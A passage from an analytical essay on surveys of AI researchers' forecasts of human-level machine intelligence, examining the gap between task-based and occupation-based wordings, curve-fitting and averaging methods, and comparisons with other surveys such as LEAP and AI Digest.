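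| HLMI | 12 | 8 to 17 |
| AI researcher | 22 | 9 to 35 |
| Last occupation named by the respondent | 32 | 5 to 59 |
| FAOL | 38 | 13 to 62 |

The forecast for FAOL moved by about as much as the forecast for the last occupation and by three times as much as the forecast for HLMI. The intervals are wide, so the match could be partly luck. A better test would be to count how many people in the responses AI Impacts has published gave the same date for FAOL as for the occupation they had named.

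The examples cannot be the only cause, because the 2023 forecast for surgeon was already later than the one for HLMI, and respondents gave it before they had named a last occupation. The examples may make people consider difficult work that "every task" also covers but doesn't bring to mind, in which case the FAOL group gave the more careful answer.

### How much thought went into the answers

Many respondents had probably never considered the question before the survey. Of those who answered a 2023 question about how much they had thought about when HLMI or something similar would arrive, only 7.6% said "a great deal". People who make up a forecast on the spot are likely to be sensitive to wording.

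Some of the FAOL group's answers were also inconsistent. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia put the automation of AI research 109 years away and the automation of all occupations 104 years away. Because AI research is an occupation, these dates would be impossible if everyone had answered both questions consistently. The sample was small, with 97 FAOL responses from all regions, and the European and North American dates were in the right order.

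In every survey, FAOL has been forecast more than sixty years later than HLMI. If lack of thought were the only cause, the answers would vary in both directions, and FAOL would sometimes be forecast before HLMI. Something about the two questions must therefore shift people's answers in the same direction each time.

### One event or two

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They call the difference a framing effect to the extent that the two questions refer to the same event, but they allow that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected. Adamczewski treats the questions as two framings of one question and combines their answers into a single forecast.

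A framing effect of this size is possible. The preprint cites a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers than these graduates, but probably not more practice at forecasting dates a century away.

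Answers to another question in the survey make it hard to believe that researchers see HLMI and FAOL as separate events some seventy years apart. Some respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist and estimate how soon afterward machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers in 2023 were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. Being vastly better at all professions is a much higher standard than FAOL, so if respondents expected FAOL to come seventy years after HLMI, they should have given a thirty-year chance far below 60%.

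The latest change is also consistent with a single belief underlying both forecasts. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, about 35% in both cases. Both groups of respondents seem to have reacted to the same news about AI and expressed their reaction on different scales. But this may be a coincidence, because between 2016 and 2022 the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date hardly changed.

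The best evidence that some respondents saw FAOL and HLMI as different events is that opinion on FAOL is divided. Adamczewski looked at the probabilities that each respondent's curve implies for particular years. For 2080 and 2100, one large group put FAOL near 0% and another put it near 100%, with fewer people in between. Forecasts for HLMI did not split this way in any year. One would expect this difference if some respondents took FAOL to mean roughly the same as HLMI and others took it to mean the end of human employment.

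The same pattern could also arise without respondents reading the question differently. The median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100, while individual respondents' 50% dates ranged from 20 to 200 years even with the most extreme answers excluded. When individuals are that confident and disagree that much, most of them will be close to 0% or 100% for any year near the middle.

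The gap looks mainly like a framing effect, though a minority of respondents seem to have had a different event in mind. That doesn't show which date is closer to what researchers believe. The survey also asks people how far their own research area has moved toward human-level performance since they joined it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a third estimate, with a median of 19 years in 2023, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But research areas such as speech recognition are a poor sample of human work, and Grace and colleagues point out that no particular share of them has to reach human level before machines can do everything. Adamczewski mentions the more sceptical view that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable", which would mean researchers have no settled belief for either date to reflect.

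### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The two question blocks differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. A future survey could vary the differences separately by asking each respondent about either "every task" or "every occupation", with or without the assumption that science continues undisrupted, and with or without examples beforehand. If as many people took part as answered these questions in 2023, each of the eight versions would have about 310 respondents, more than the 202 who answered about FAOL in 2022.

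The examples for tasks would have to match those for occupations. Instead of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, people might consider driving a loaded truck across the country, removing a gallbladder, selling a customer a pair of shoes and running a machine learning study. They would then name a task they expected to be among the last. The rest of the wording, including "could be built", would be the same in all eight versions.

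| Main cause of the gap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The assumption about science | Later dates wherever the assumption is missing, for tasks and occupations alike |
| Thinking about examples | Later dates wherever examples come first, for tasks and occupations alike |
| The word "occupation" | Later dates for occupations in every version |
| Examples that matter only for jobs | Later dates only for occupations with examples |

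Even if the experiment showed that the word "occupation" caused the later date, it would not show whether respondents had misunderstood the word or had a good reason for their answer. The survey could then show everyone the other definition, ask for a second date and let them revise the first. Respondents who bring the two dates closer together were responding to the framing. Those who still put FAOL decades later should be able to describe an occupation that machines could not do even though they could do every task in it.

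Respondents' descriptions would be more useful than another set of dates. A respondent who writes that no hospital would hire a robot surgeon is thinking about adoption. One who writes that a surgeon also has to decide whether to operate at all had left that task out of "every task", so their HLMI date is the one that needs to change.

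## How the answers become a single year

The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations comes from the questions, but the 2047 date also depends on the calculation that turns 1,714 sets of answers into one year. Different methods of cleaning the answers, fitting the curves or averaging them could change the date even if every respondent's answers stayed the same.

### From three answers to a curve

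Some answers need correcting or removing first. If a respondent writes "2033" when the question asks for a number of years, Grace and colleagues change it to 10. They record "never" as 100 million years. In 2023 they dropped about 1,350 of 17,793 sets of answers about milestones (under 8%), mostly because the answers were incomplete or because they gave a milestone a lower chance of being reached by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

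They then fit a gamma curve to each remaining set. This is a smooth curve that starts at 0% today and rises towards 100%:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, from x = 0 to x = t/θ

F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. k determines the curve's shape, and θ stretches it along the time axis. A computer fits the curve to the respondent's three points by searching for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's.

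The aggregate forecast for each year is the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for that year.

### Three invented respondents

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo answer the fixed-probabilities question about HLMI:

| | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Ben | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Cleo | 30 | 100 | 230 |

All three sets of answers lie very close to gamma curves with k = 2, for which the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ). The values of θ are about 6 for Ada, 18 for Ben and 60 for Cleo. The curves give these probabilities:

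| Years from now | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 1% | 21% | 11% |
| 20 | 85% | 31% | 5% | 40% | 31% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 9% | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 77% | 21% | 66% | 77% |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% | 98% |

The mean reaches 50% after about 28 years, so that would be the headline date. The median, which here is always Ben's probability, reaches 50% after 30 years. The two methods differ much more elsewhere on the curve. The mean reaches 20% after 10 years and the median after 15, while the mean reaches 80% after 89 years and the median after 54.

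If Cleo says "never" instead, the median doesn't change, but the mean reaches 50% after 32 years rather than 28. The mean also can't rise above 67%, because one respondent in three stays at zero.

Averaging the years would be simpler, but it fails as soon as anyone answers "never". The mean of 10, 30 and 100 years is 47 years. If the 100-year answer is replaced by "never", recorded as 100 million years, the mean becomes 33 million years. Adamczewski reports that in the 2023 survey data, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years. Three "never" answers out of nearly 400 would be enough to produce a mean of that size.

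### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

The form of the question has a large effect even when the definition of HLMI is the same. In 2023, the 837 respondents who got fixed-years questions gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2057, 34 years away. The 875 who got fixed-probabilities questions gave it the same chance by 2040, 17 years away. The software assigned the forms at random, so differences between the two groups of people are very unlikely to explain the gap.

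The difference already appears in the raw medians, so the curve fitting doesn't create it either. The median answer was 20 years when the question asked how long until a 50% chance of HLMI, but only 30% when it asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years. The difference also appears for single occupations. For retail salesperson, the median fixed-years answer was a 50% chance by 2043, but only about 15% of the fixed-probabilities answers put the 50% point that late.

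Part of the reason may be that asking when something will be 90% likely suggests that it will happen eventually. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both forms to ask when AI might have experiences of its own. Its fixed-probability form had no "never" option, and the report warns that this may have made the forecasts earlier. ESPAI respondents could type "never", but they had to think of it themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can still say when it will have a 10% chance, and the two forms disagree there as well. The median answer was 5 years when the question fixed the probability at 10%, but 10% when it fixed the time at 10 years.

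The years in the question may also affect the answers. A respondent who has never thought about HLMI could take 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about the relevant timescale and spread round percentages across them. The other fixed-years questions use 50 years instead of 40. Grace and colleagues explain that this discrepancy began as a mistake in an earlier survey and that they kept it for consistency. Giving half of the respondents 40 years and the other half 50 would show whether the choice matters.

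In the preprint, Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The combined forecast is 24 years, slightly less than the midpoint of 17 and 34, because they average probabilities rather than years. AI Impacts has kept both forms in every survey because the answers are sensitive to them, so a change in form cannot explain why the forecast moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But a survey that used only one form would have reported either 2040 or 2057 for the same researchers.

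### Where the gamma curve goes wrong

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. Once it passes through the 10% and 50% points, its 90% point is fixed. A respondent might answer 10, 20 and 200 years, perhaps because they think HLMI will come either soon or after a very long delay. The gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after 35 years, not 200.

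The fitting method produces this curve because it measures errors in percentage points. After 200 years the curve is at almost exactly 100%, only ten points above the respondent's 90%, and any curve that came closer would miss the other two points by more. Adamczewski found real cases like this. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of nine to one, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%, or odds of thousands to one. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

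One remedy is to measure errors differently. Adamczewski recommends the log loss, which for a respondent's probability p and the curve's probability q is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

added up over the three points. If p is 90%, squared error treats a curve at 80% and a curve at 99.98% as about equally wrong. Under the log loss, the second adds about fourteen times as large a penalty as the first, so the fitted curve no longer ignores the respondent's last answer. Adamczewski also tried "flexible" curves that pass through all three points exactly. Their mathematics is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public.

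Neither change makes much difference to the aggregate forecast. Adamczewski points out that most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but admits to not fully understanding why the effect is so small. The team's averaging method probably limits it. The worst errors are at the 10% or 90% points, never at 50%, and an error that looks very large when expressed as odds may be only ten percentage points. If 15% of respondents had curves ten points too high in the same year, the average would rise by 1.5 points, which would move a date near 2047 by a year or so. The gamma curve therefore describes some individuals badly but is adequate for finding the headline date.

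### Mean or median

When Adamczewski replaces the mean with the median, the effect is similar to the one in the invented example. For HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. The median curve is steeper, so it makes researchers as a group look more certain about the timing.

The mean has a natural interpretation as the chance you would give HLMI if you picked a respondent at random and adopted their view. However, it lets a minority with extreme views keep the curve low for centuries. The median avoids that, but it can change abruptly when opinion is split. If 51 people out of 100 are certain that a milestone will have arrived by 2100 and 49 are certain that it won't, the median is 100% and the mean is 51%. If two of the 51 change sides, the median drops to zero. This is a concern for FAOL, because opinion about it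 splits in much this way for 2080 and 2100.

Statisticians often recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, changing a pair of forecasts from 1% and 10% to 0.1% and 10% barely lowers the ordinary mean, from 5.5% to 5.05%, but lowers the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%. But the geometric mean of odds fails on the survey data, because a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% can determine the combined result regardless of the other answers.

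Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, so the difference between the two results is better treated as uncertainty about the forecast than as a correction to it.

### The pooled forecast

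The reanalysis also combines the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL). More people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resamples the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

This forecast differs from the published one in its pooling, its use of the median and its flexible curves. The mean of the pooled answers would help separate the effects of these differences. With equal weights, that mean lies halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves, so it can be estimated.

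| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled, mean (rough estimate) | About 2036 | 2070s | After 2110 |
| Pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The estimates in the third row are linear interpolations between the known points. The 2110 figure needs no interpolation because HLMI is at 80% and FAOL at 50% that year, so the pooled mean is 65% and reaches 80% only later. Pooling therefore accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. Using the median mostly affects the ends, making the 20% date about twelve years later and the 80% date earlier.

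The second row also shows how fragile distant dates are. Adamczewski's rerun of the team's method puts FAOL at 50% in 2110, while the published date is 2116. The FAOL curve is so flat by then that a tiny difference in probability shifts the date by several years.

### How far respondents disagree

A single curve doesn't show most of the disagreement, so Adamczewski also reports the middle half of respondents, excluding the lowest and highest quarters of probabilities. For 2048, the middle half ranges from a 1% to a 60% chance that all tasks or occupations can be automated. For 2103, it ranges from 25% to 100%. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

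Some of this spread comes from the questions. The pooled respondents saw two definitions and two question forms, so two people with the same beliefs could give very different answers.

Commenters on *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, have criticized the 100% at the top of the range. One doubted that people who were certain of automation by 2103 were really experts, and another called them overconfident. The complaint is partly fair, because some respondents do type 100% for distant years. But the survey didn't ask anyone about 2103, so much of the apparent certainty could come from extending the curves well beyond the answers. Ada, from the invented example, gave a 90% chance within 23 years and no answer for later dates, yet her gamma curve reaches 99.998% after 80 years.

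### Whether to pool tasks and occupations

Adamczewski argues for pooling on the grounds that one number will spread no matter what the survey team publishes, and that readers with two to choose from can pick the one that suits them. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results to see which number they used. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

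Seven articles are a small sample, but the pattern has continued. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, lists 2047 among its key findings and mentions the effect of other wordings only under the limitations of surveys. The pattern may not come from bias, since the HLMI result comes first in the paper and more than twice as many people answered that question. Still, readers of these articles don't learn that a nearly identical question produced a date in the next century.

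The main objection to pooling is that some respondents may have taken FAOL to mean the end of human employment. In that case, 2073 mixes a forecast of what machines can do with a forecast of what society will look like, and describes neither. Adamczewski replies that the team already averages fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to averaging across framings should object to that too. This reply is only partly convincing, because those two forms share a definition and so certainly concern the same event, but it is disputed whether the tasks and occupations questions do.

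Even if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the halfway point isn't necessarily the best estimate. It would be if the two wordings pushed people equally far in opposite directions, but there is no evidence that they do. The FAOL answers should get more weight if the occupations named beforehand made people think harder, and less if they made people fixate on the hardest cases. Weighting respondents equally, instead of questions, would also make the pooled mean about a decade earlier on the same straight-line estimate.

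The pooled forecast is a reasonable summary of what researchers say when asked about full automation in different ways, but it is not a forecast of HLMI as the questionnaire defines it. The HLMI curve is the right one to cite for that, with the FAOL date beside it as a warning. Adamczewski also wants the separate results kept available and advises against reducing any version to its 50% year. The suggested short form instead gives two points, unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

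### Which choices move the date most

| Choice | 50% dates | Difference | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks or occupations | 2047 or 2116 | 69 years | The definition |
| HLMI alone or pooled with FAOL | 2047 or 2073 | 26 years | Mostly the mix of definitions |
| Fixed probabilities or fixed years | 2040 or 2057 | 17 years | The form of the question |
| Mean or median, pooled answers | 2070s or 2073 | Probably a few years | The averaging |
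| Older or newer code and data cleaning | 2059 or 2060 (2022 survey) | 1 year | The processing |
| Gamma or flexible curves | Almost the same | Very small | The curve fitting |

The text respondents read therefore affects the result far more than how analysts process their answers, at least for the 50% date. The choice between mean and median ranks several places higher in influence for the 20% and 80% dates.

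The ranking will matter when the results of the 2024 survey appear. The group that runs the survey recommended the reanalysis in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and Adamczewski says the group plans to use the new code, which can reproduce both the old method and the new one, for future surveys. If the 2024 headline is a pooled median, it should be compared with 2073, because comparing it with 2047 could make a change of method look like a 26-year change of opinion.

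## Forecasts under other definitions

If requirements such as "every task" and "more cheaply" help push the forecast for HLMI back to 2047, a definition that relaxes them should give an earlier date. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions instead of every task, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used the same definition with other respondents. Zhang and colleagues asked about 90% of tasks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) restricted the question to cognitive tasks, and the Forecasting Research Institute restricted it to non-physical ones.

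| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | Standard of comparison | Cost limit | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012/13 | 170 people from four groups | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | None | 2040 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI experts | Same | Same | None | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 101 robotics experts | Same | Same | None | 2065 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 548 non-experts | Same | Same | None | 2039 |
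| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 machine learning researchers | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid for the task in 2019 | None | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 49 people from the 2016 ESPAI | Every task | Better than human workers | Below human cost | 2076 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | Every task | Better than human workers | Below human cost | 2047 |
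| Binksmith and colleagues, 2024/25 | Up to 421 volunteers | Every cognitive task | Better than human workers | Below human cost | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts on its panel | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times human cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

Harder definitions did not consistently lead to later forecasts. The ESPAI's definition covers the most work, and its forecasts included both 2047 and 2076, while forecasts under Müller and Bostrom's definition, probably the easiest to meet, ranged from 2039 to 2065. The analysts also combined answers in different ways, but that is unlikely to explain differences of decades.

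### The same definition, different people

Müller and Bostrom wanted a definition based on what a machine can do. They also wanted to avoid the term "artificial general intelligence", which they feared people would associate with a particular camp. One expert still wrote back, unable to say what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most professions", which could also mean the professions most people work in. If 100 of 1,000 professions employed more than half of all workers, a machine that mastered those 100 could do most people's jobs but only a tenth of the professions.

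The respondents came from four groups. The 72 who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median was 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for both members of a Greek AI association and the most-cited AI authors. Across all respondents, the median was 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. These medians exclude respondents who answered "never", as 4% did for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date.

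Walsh suspected that the conference attendees who specialised in general AI had made the forecast date earlier. In early 2017, Walsh used the same definition to survey authors from two broader AI conferences, roboticists, and readers of The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics. The readers' median forecast was 2039, more than two decades earlier than that of either expert group.

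The specialists in general AI explain only part of the difference between the two surveys. Without them, Müller and Bostrom's overall median would lie between 2048 and 2050, because a combined median cannot fall outside the range of its groups' medians. That is still at least 11 years earlier than the date from Walsh's AI experts. The questions asked beforehand may explain some of the rest. Müller and Bostrom first asked people to pick research approaches that might lead to HLMI, which could have made it seem within reach. Walsh first asked people whether automation threatened each of 70 occupations within two decades, which may have drawn attention to hard cases, as may the occupations that come before the FAOL question. But the readers of The Conversation considered the same 70 occupations and still gave 2039, so considering examples does not make everyone's forecast late.

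Walsh's dates are approximate. Respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh interpolated between the two, so the difference between 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists means little. The experts' dates for a 90% chance, 2109 and 2118, are even less reliable. The only options beyond 2100 were "after 2100" and "never", so these dates must depend on an end point that Walsh assumed.

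Walsh's definition is much easier to meet than the ESPAI's, yet the AI experts' date of 2061 matches the 2016 ESPAI's.

People distinguish between standards when they see them together. Müller and Bostrom cite a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference, who gave 2030 for a machine passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (imitating a person in conversation) and 2045 for doing Nobel-quality research. Müller and Bostrom also asked their own respondents how soon after HLMI a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty, but the most-cited authors gave 50% within thirty. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents likewise gave much later dates for 99% of tasks than for 90%.

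Someone who sees only one definition can't compare it with others, and may give a date for human-level AI as they imagine it. That would explain why Walsh's experts and the ESPAI's agreed. Some wordings still make a large difference, as the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations shows. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 100 of 123 people thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence", or would never do it.

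### Ninety per cent of tasks

Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing definitions directly. In autumn 2019, they wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and asked about a milestone they called "human-level machine intelligence". Unlike the ESPAI's definition, theirs takes its tasks from O*NET, specifies the comparison worker and the year, and has no cost condition.

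They also sent the original wording again to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. They could match 49 of the replies to the same person's earlier forecast.

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample (different people each time) | 2058, ESPAI wording | 2060, new wording |
| The 49 who returned | 2062, ESPAI wording | 2076, ESPAI wording |

The 2058 in the table is Zhang and colleagues' recalculation of the 2016 result, published as 2061, using their own method of averaging.

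In 2019, the forecast date was 16 years earlier under the new wording than under the old one. But in 2016, the returning respondents had already given a date four years later than the full sample did, so 12 years is a fairer estimate of the definition's effect. Comparing the two main samples suggests no effect, because the date was two years later under the easier definition, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p about 0.6).

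Both results could be right if researchers in general became more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, as the returning group apparently did, and the easier wording cancelled this out. However, most forecasts for individual milestones moved earlier over the same period, which makes a general rise in pessimism unlikely.

The returning group's shift is doubtful because it is not statistically significant (p about 0.1) and the two question forms gave opposite results. Among the 22 people who got fixed-years questions, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who got fixed-probabilities questions, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which is a slightly earlier date even after accounting for the time between surveys.

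The two groups' questions also differed in more than the definition. Only the returning group had to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and their fixed-years question ended at 40 years instead of 50. Zhang and colleagues could have isolated the definition's effect by randomly giving half of the new sample the old wording. As it is, their results are compatible with no effect or with one of around 12 years.

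The form of the question had a clearer effect. In Zhang and colleagues' regression, fixed-probabilities questions made the wait for the milestone about 43% shorter. (The paper's text has 57%, apparently because it treats a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The actual ratio is e^(−0.57), or 0.57, which is a reduction of 43%.)

They also found that respondents who gave early dates for particular milestones, such as proving publishable theorems or assembling IKEA furniture, were no more likely than others to give an early date for human-level machine intelligence. This may explain why the share of tasks matters so little, and it is further evidence that few people reach their date by working through tasks one at a time. However, each respondent forecast only three milestones, which makes a weak relationship hard to detect.

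### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that meets the standard in the table's last row. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also estimated the year in which this would happen if it did.

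The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

This is surprising, because one would expect a date well before 2047. The definition is easier to meet than HLMI in three ways. It excludes physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and allows it to cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered two and a half years after the ESPAI's respondents, and AI had improved a great deal in that time.

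The conditional form of the question makes the panel's date look earlier than it is. The year 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, so the overall chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065 gives a date of about 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but it makes the panel's date about ten years later than the ESPAI's, rather than three. The difference would be smaller if panelists left 20% mainly for wars and other disruptions, which ESPAI respondents are told to ignore.

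Other parts of the definition make AGI harder to reach than HLMI:

- The system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile. Müller and Bostrom's question about surpassing every human suggests that a higher standard can add decades, although the 90th percentile is a much smaller step up from a typical worker. A footnote in the institute's post describes the standard as "the top human performance", which is higher again.
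- The 90% threshold applies within every occupation. Suppose there are 100 occupations with equally many tasks, and machines can do everything in 95 of them and nothing in the other five. They can do 95% of all tasks, enough for Zhang and colleagues' definition, but they fail LEAP's.
- One commercially available system must do it all. HLMI allows a collection of machines, and nobody has to sell them. OpenAI used an internal system for its Navier–Stokes proof, so a delay between what a lab can do and what it sells is realistic.
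- Most of the panel has to agree, which could take years after the system appears.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. The higher standard for the comparison worker and the requirement for a single system seem the most important, because both change what the machine must be able to do. The clauses that make the definition easier to meet may have had little effect. If the ESPAI's respondents never took "every task" literally, they were already ignoring the last few per cent of tasks, and a definition that excludes those tasks would not lead to earlier forecasts.

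The panelists may also expect slower progress than published machine learning researchers do. They are optimistic about the near term. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Most of the wait they foresee comes after that. Even their software forecasts may have been too cautious. When the survey opened, the best model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Before it closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

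The institute could ask a random half of the panel the ESPAI's question to test whether the late date was due to the panelists or the definition.

### The survey in which half expected HLMI by 2030

AI Digest ran a forecasting survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of being achieved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of them gave 2030 or earlier, and 90% gave 2040 or earlier.

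The 2030 date probably leaves out physical work. In the question as Binksmith and colleagues print it, HLMI has to accomplish "every cognitive task", and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also refers to cognitive tasks. Epoch AI instead describes the milestone as machines that do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, "seemingly including robotics", which is the ESPAI's milestone. If that description were right, the definition would explain little of the 17 years between 2030 and 2047, but the organisers are the better authority on their own question.

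That exclusion cannot explain most of the difference, because LEAP's definition also leaves out physical work and its date is 2050. LEAP is also more lenient on breadth and cost. It compares AI with a higher standard of worker, which could account for some of the twenty years, but the choice of respondents probably accounts for more. AI Digest recruited people through Twitter, a mailing list and personal networks, and people who follow a newsletter about rapid AI progress are more likely than most researchers to expect it. Epoch AI found that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, and that four fifths of those had five years or less. Three quarters of respondents put the chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

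The forecasters' median predictions for the end of 2025 were very close on two difficult benchmarks. They predicted 1.1 on RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research, and 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual results were 1.13 and 40.7%. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The AI Futures Project comments that the benchmark results would "naively" indicate that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030.

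Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it sooner, so accurate forecasts for that year don't favour either the later or the earlier dates. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to take decades, if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it.

### Scenarios instead of a threshold

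A forecast of HLMI says nothing about what AI will be able to do before it arrives. For LEAP's first survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and asked which would fit best. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used three scenarios with the same names and much the same content:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
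|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take an experienced person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

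The scenarios keep some of HLMI's conditions. They describe capability, not adoption, and they require AI to work about as reliably as a 2025 professional without costing more than that person's pay. But respondents don't have to decide what counts as a task or consider when AI will be able to do the last one, and they can give a view on partial progress.

Each scenario has the drawback of combining abilities that may develop at different speeds. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof resembles research in the rapid scenario, but it doesn't show that a robot can unload a dishwasher. Respondents have to choose the best match overall, so two who agree about every ability could choose different scenarios because one gives more weight to robotics.

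Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the survey's slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. The survey offered no option for stagnation, and respondents might have taken the slow scenario as a natural minimum. Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect general household robots until mid-2032. One of the report's authors replied that a future with less progress would still match the slow scenario best.

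The objection may still hold for robots, but it looks outdated for research. In the slow scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems" at the end of 2030, but they were already producing such solutions in mathematics in 2026.

LEAP's experts also forecast AI's impact on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. In spring 2026, the average expert gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be a "technology of the century", like electricity, and another 35% chance that it would rank higher. This scale avoids the need to define tasks and workers. But a technology's rank depends on adoption as well as capability, so these forecasts cannot replace a forecast of HLMI.

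### What the 23% meant

LEAP asked its panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. When the institute published the first LEAP results in late 2025, it reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Bouchard compared the mistake to reading a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he will win the election.

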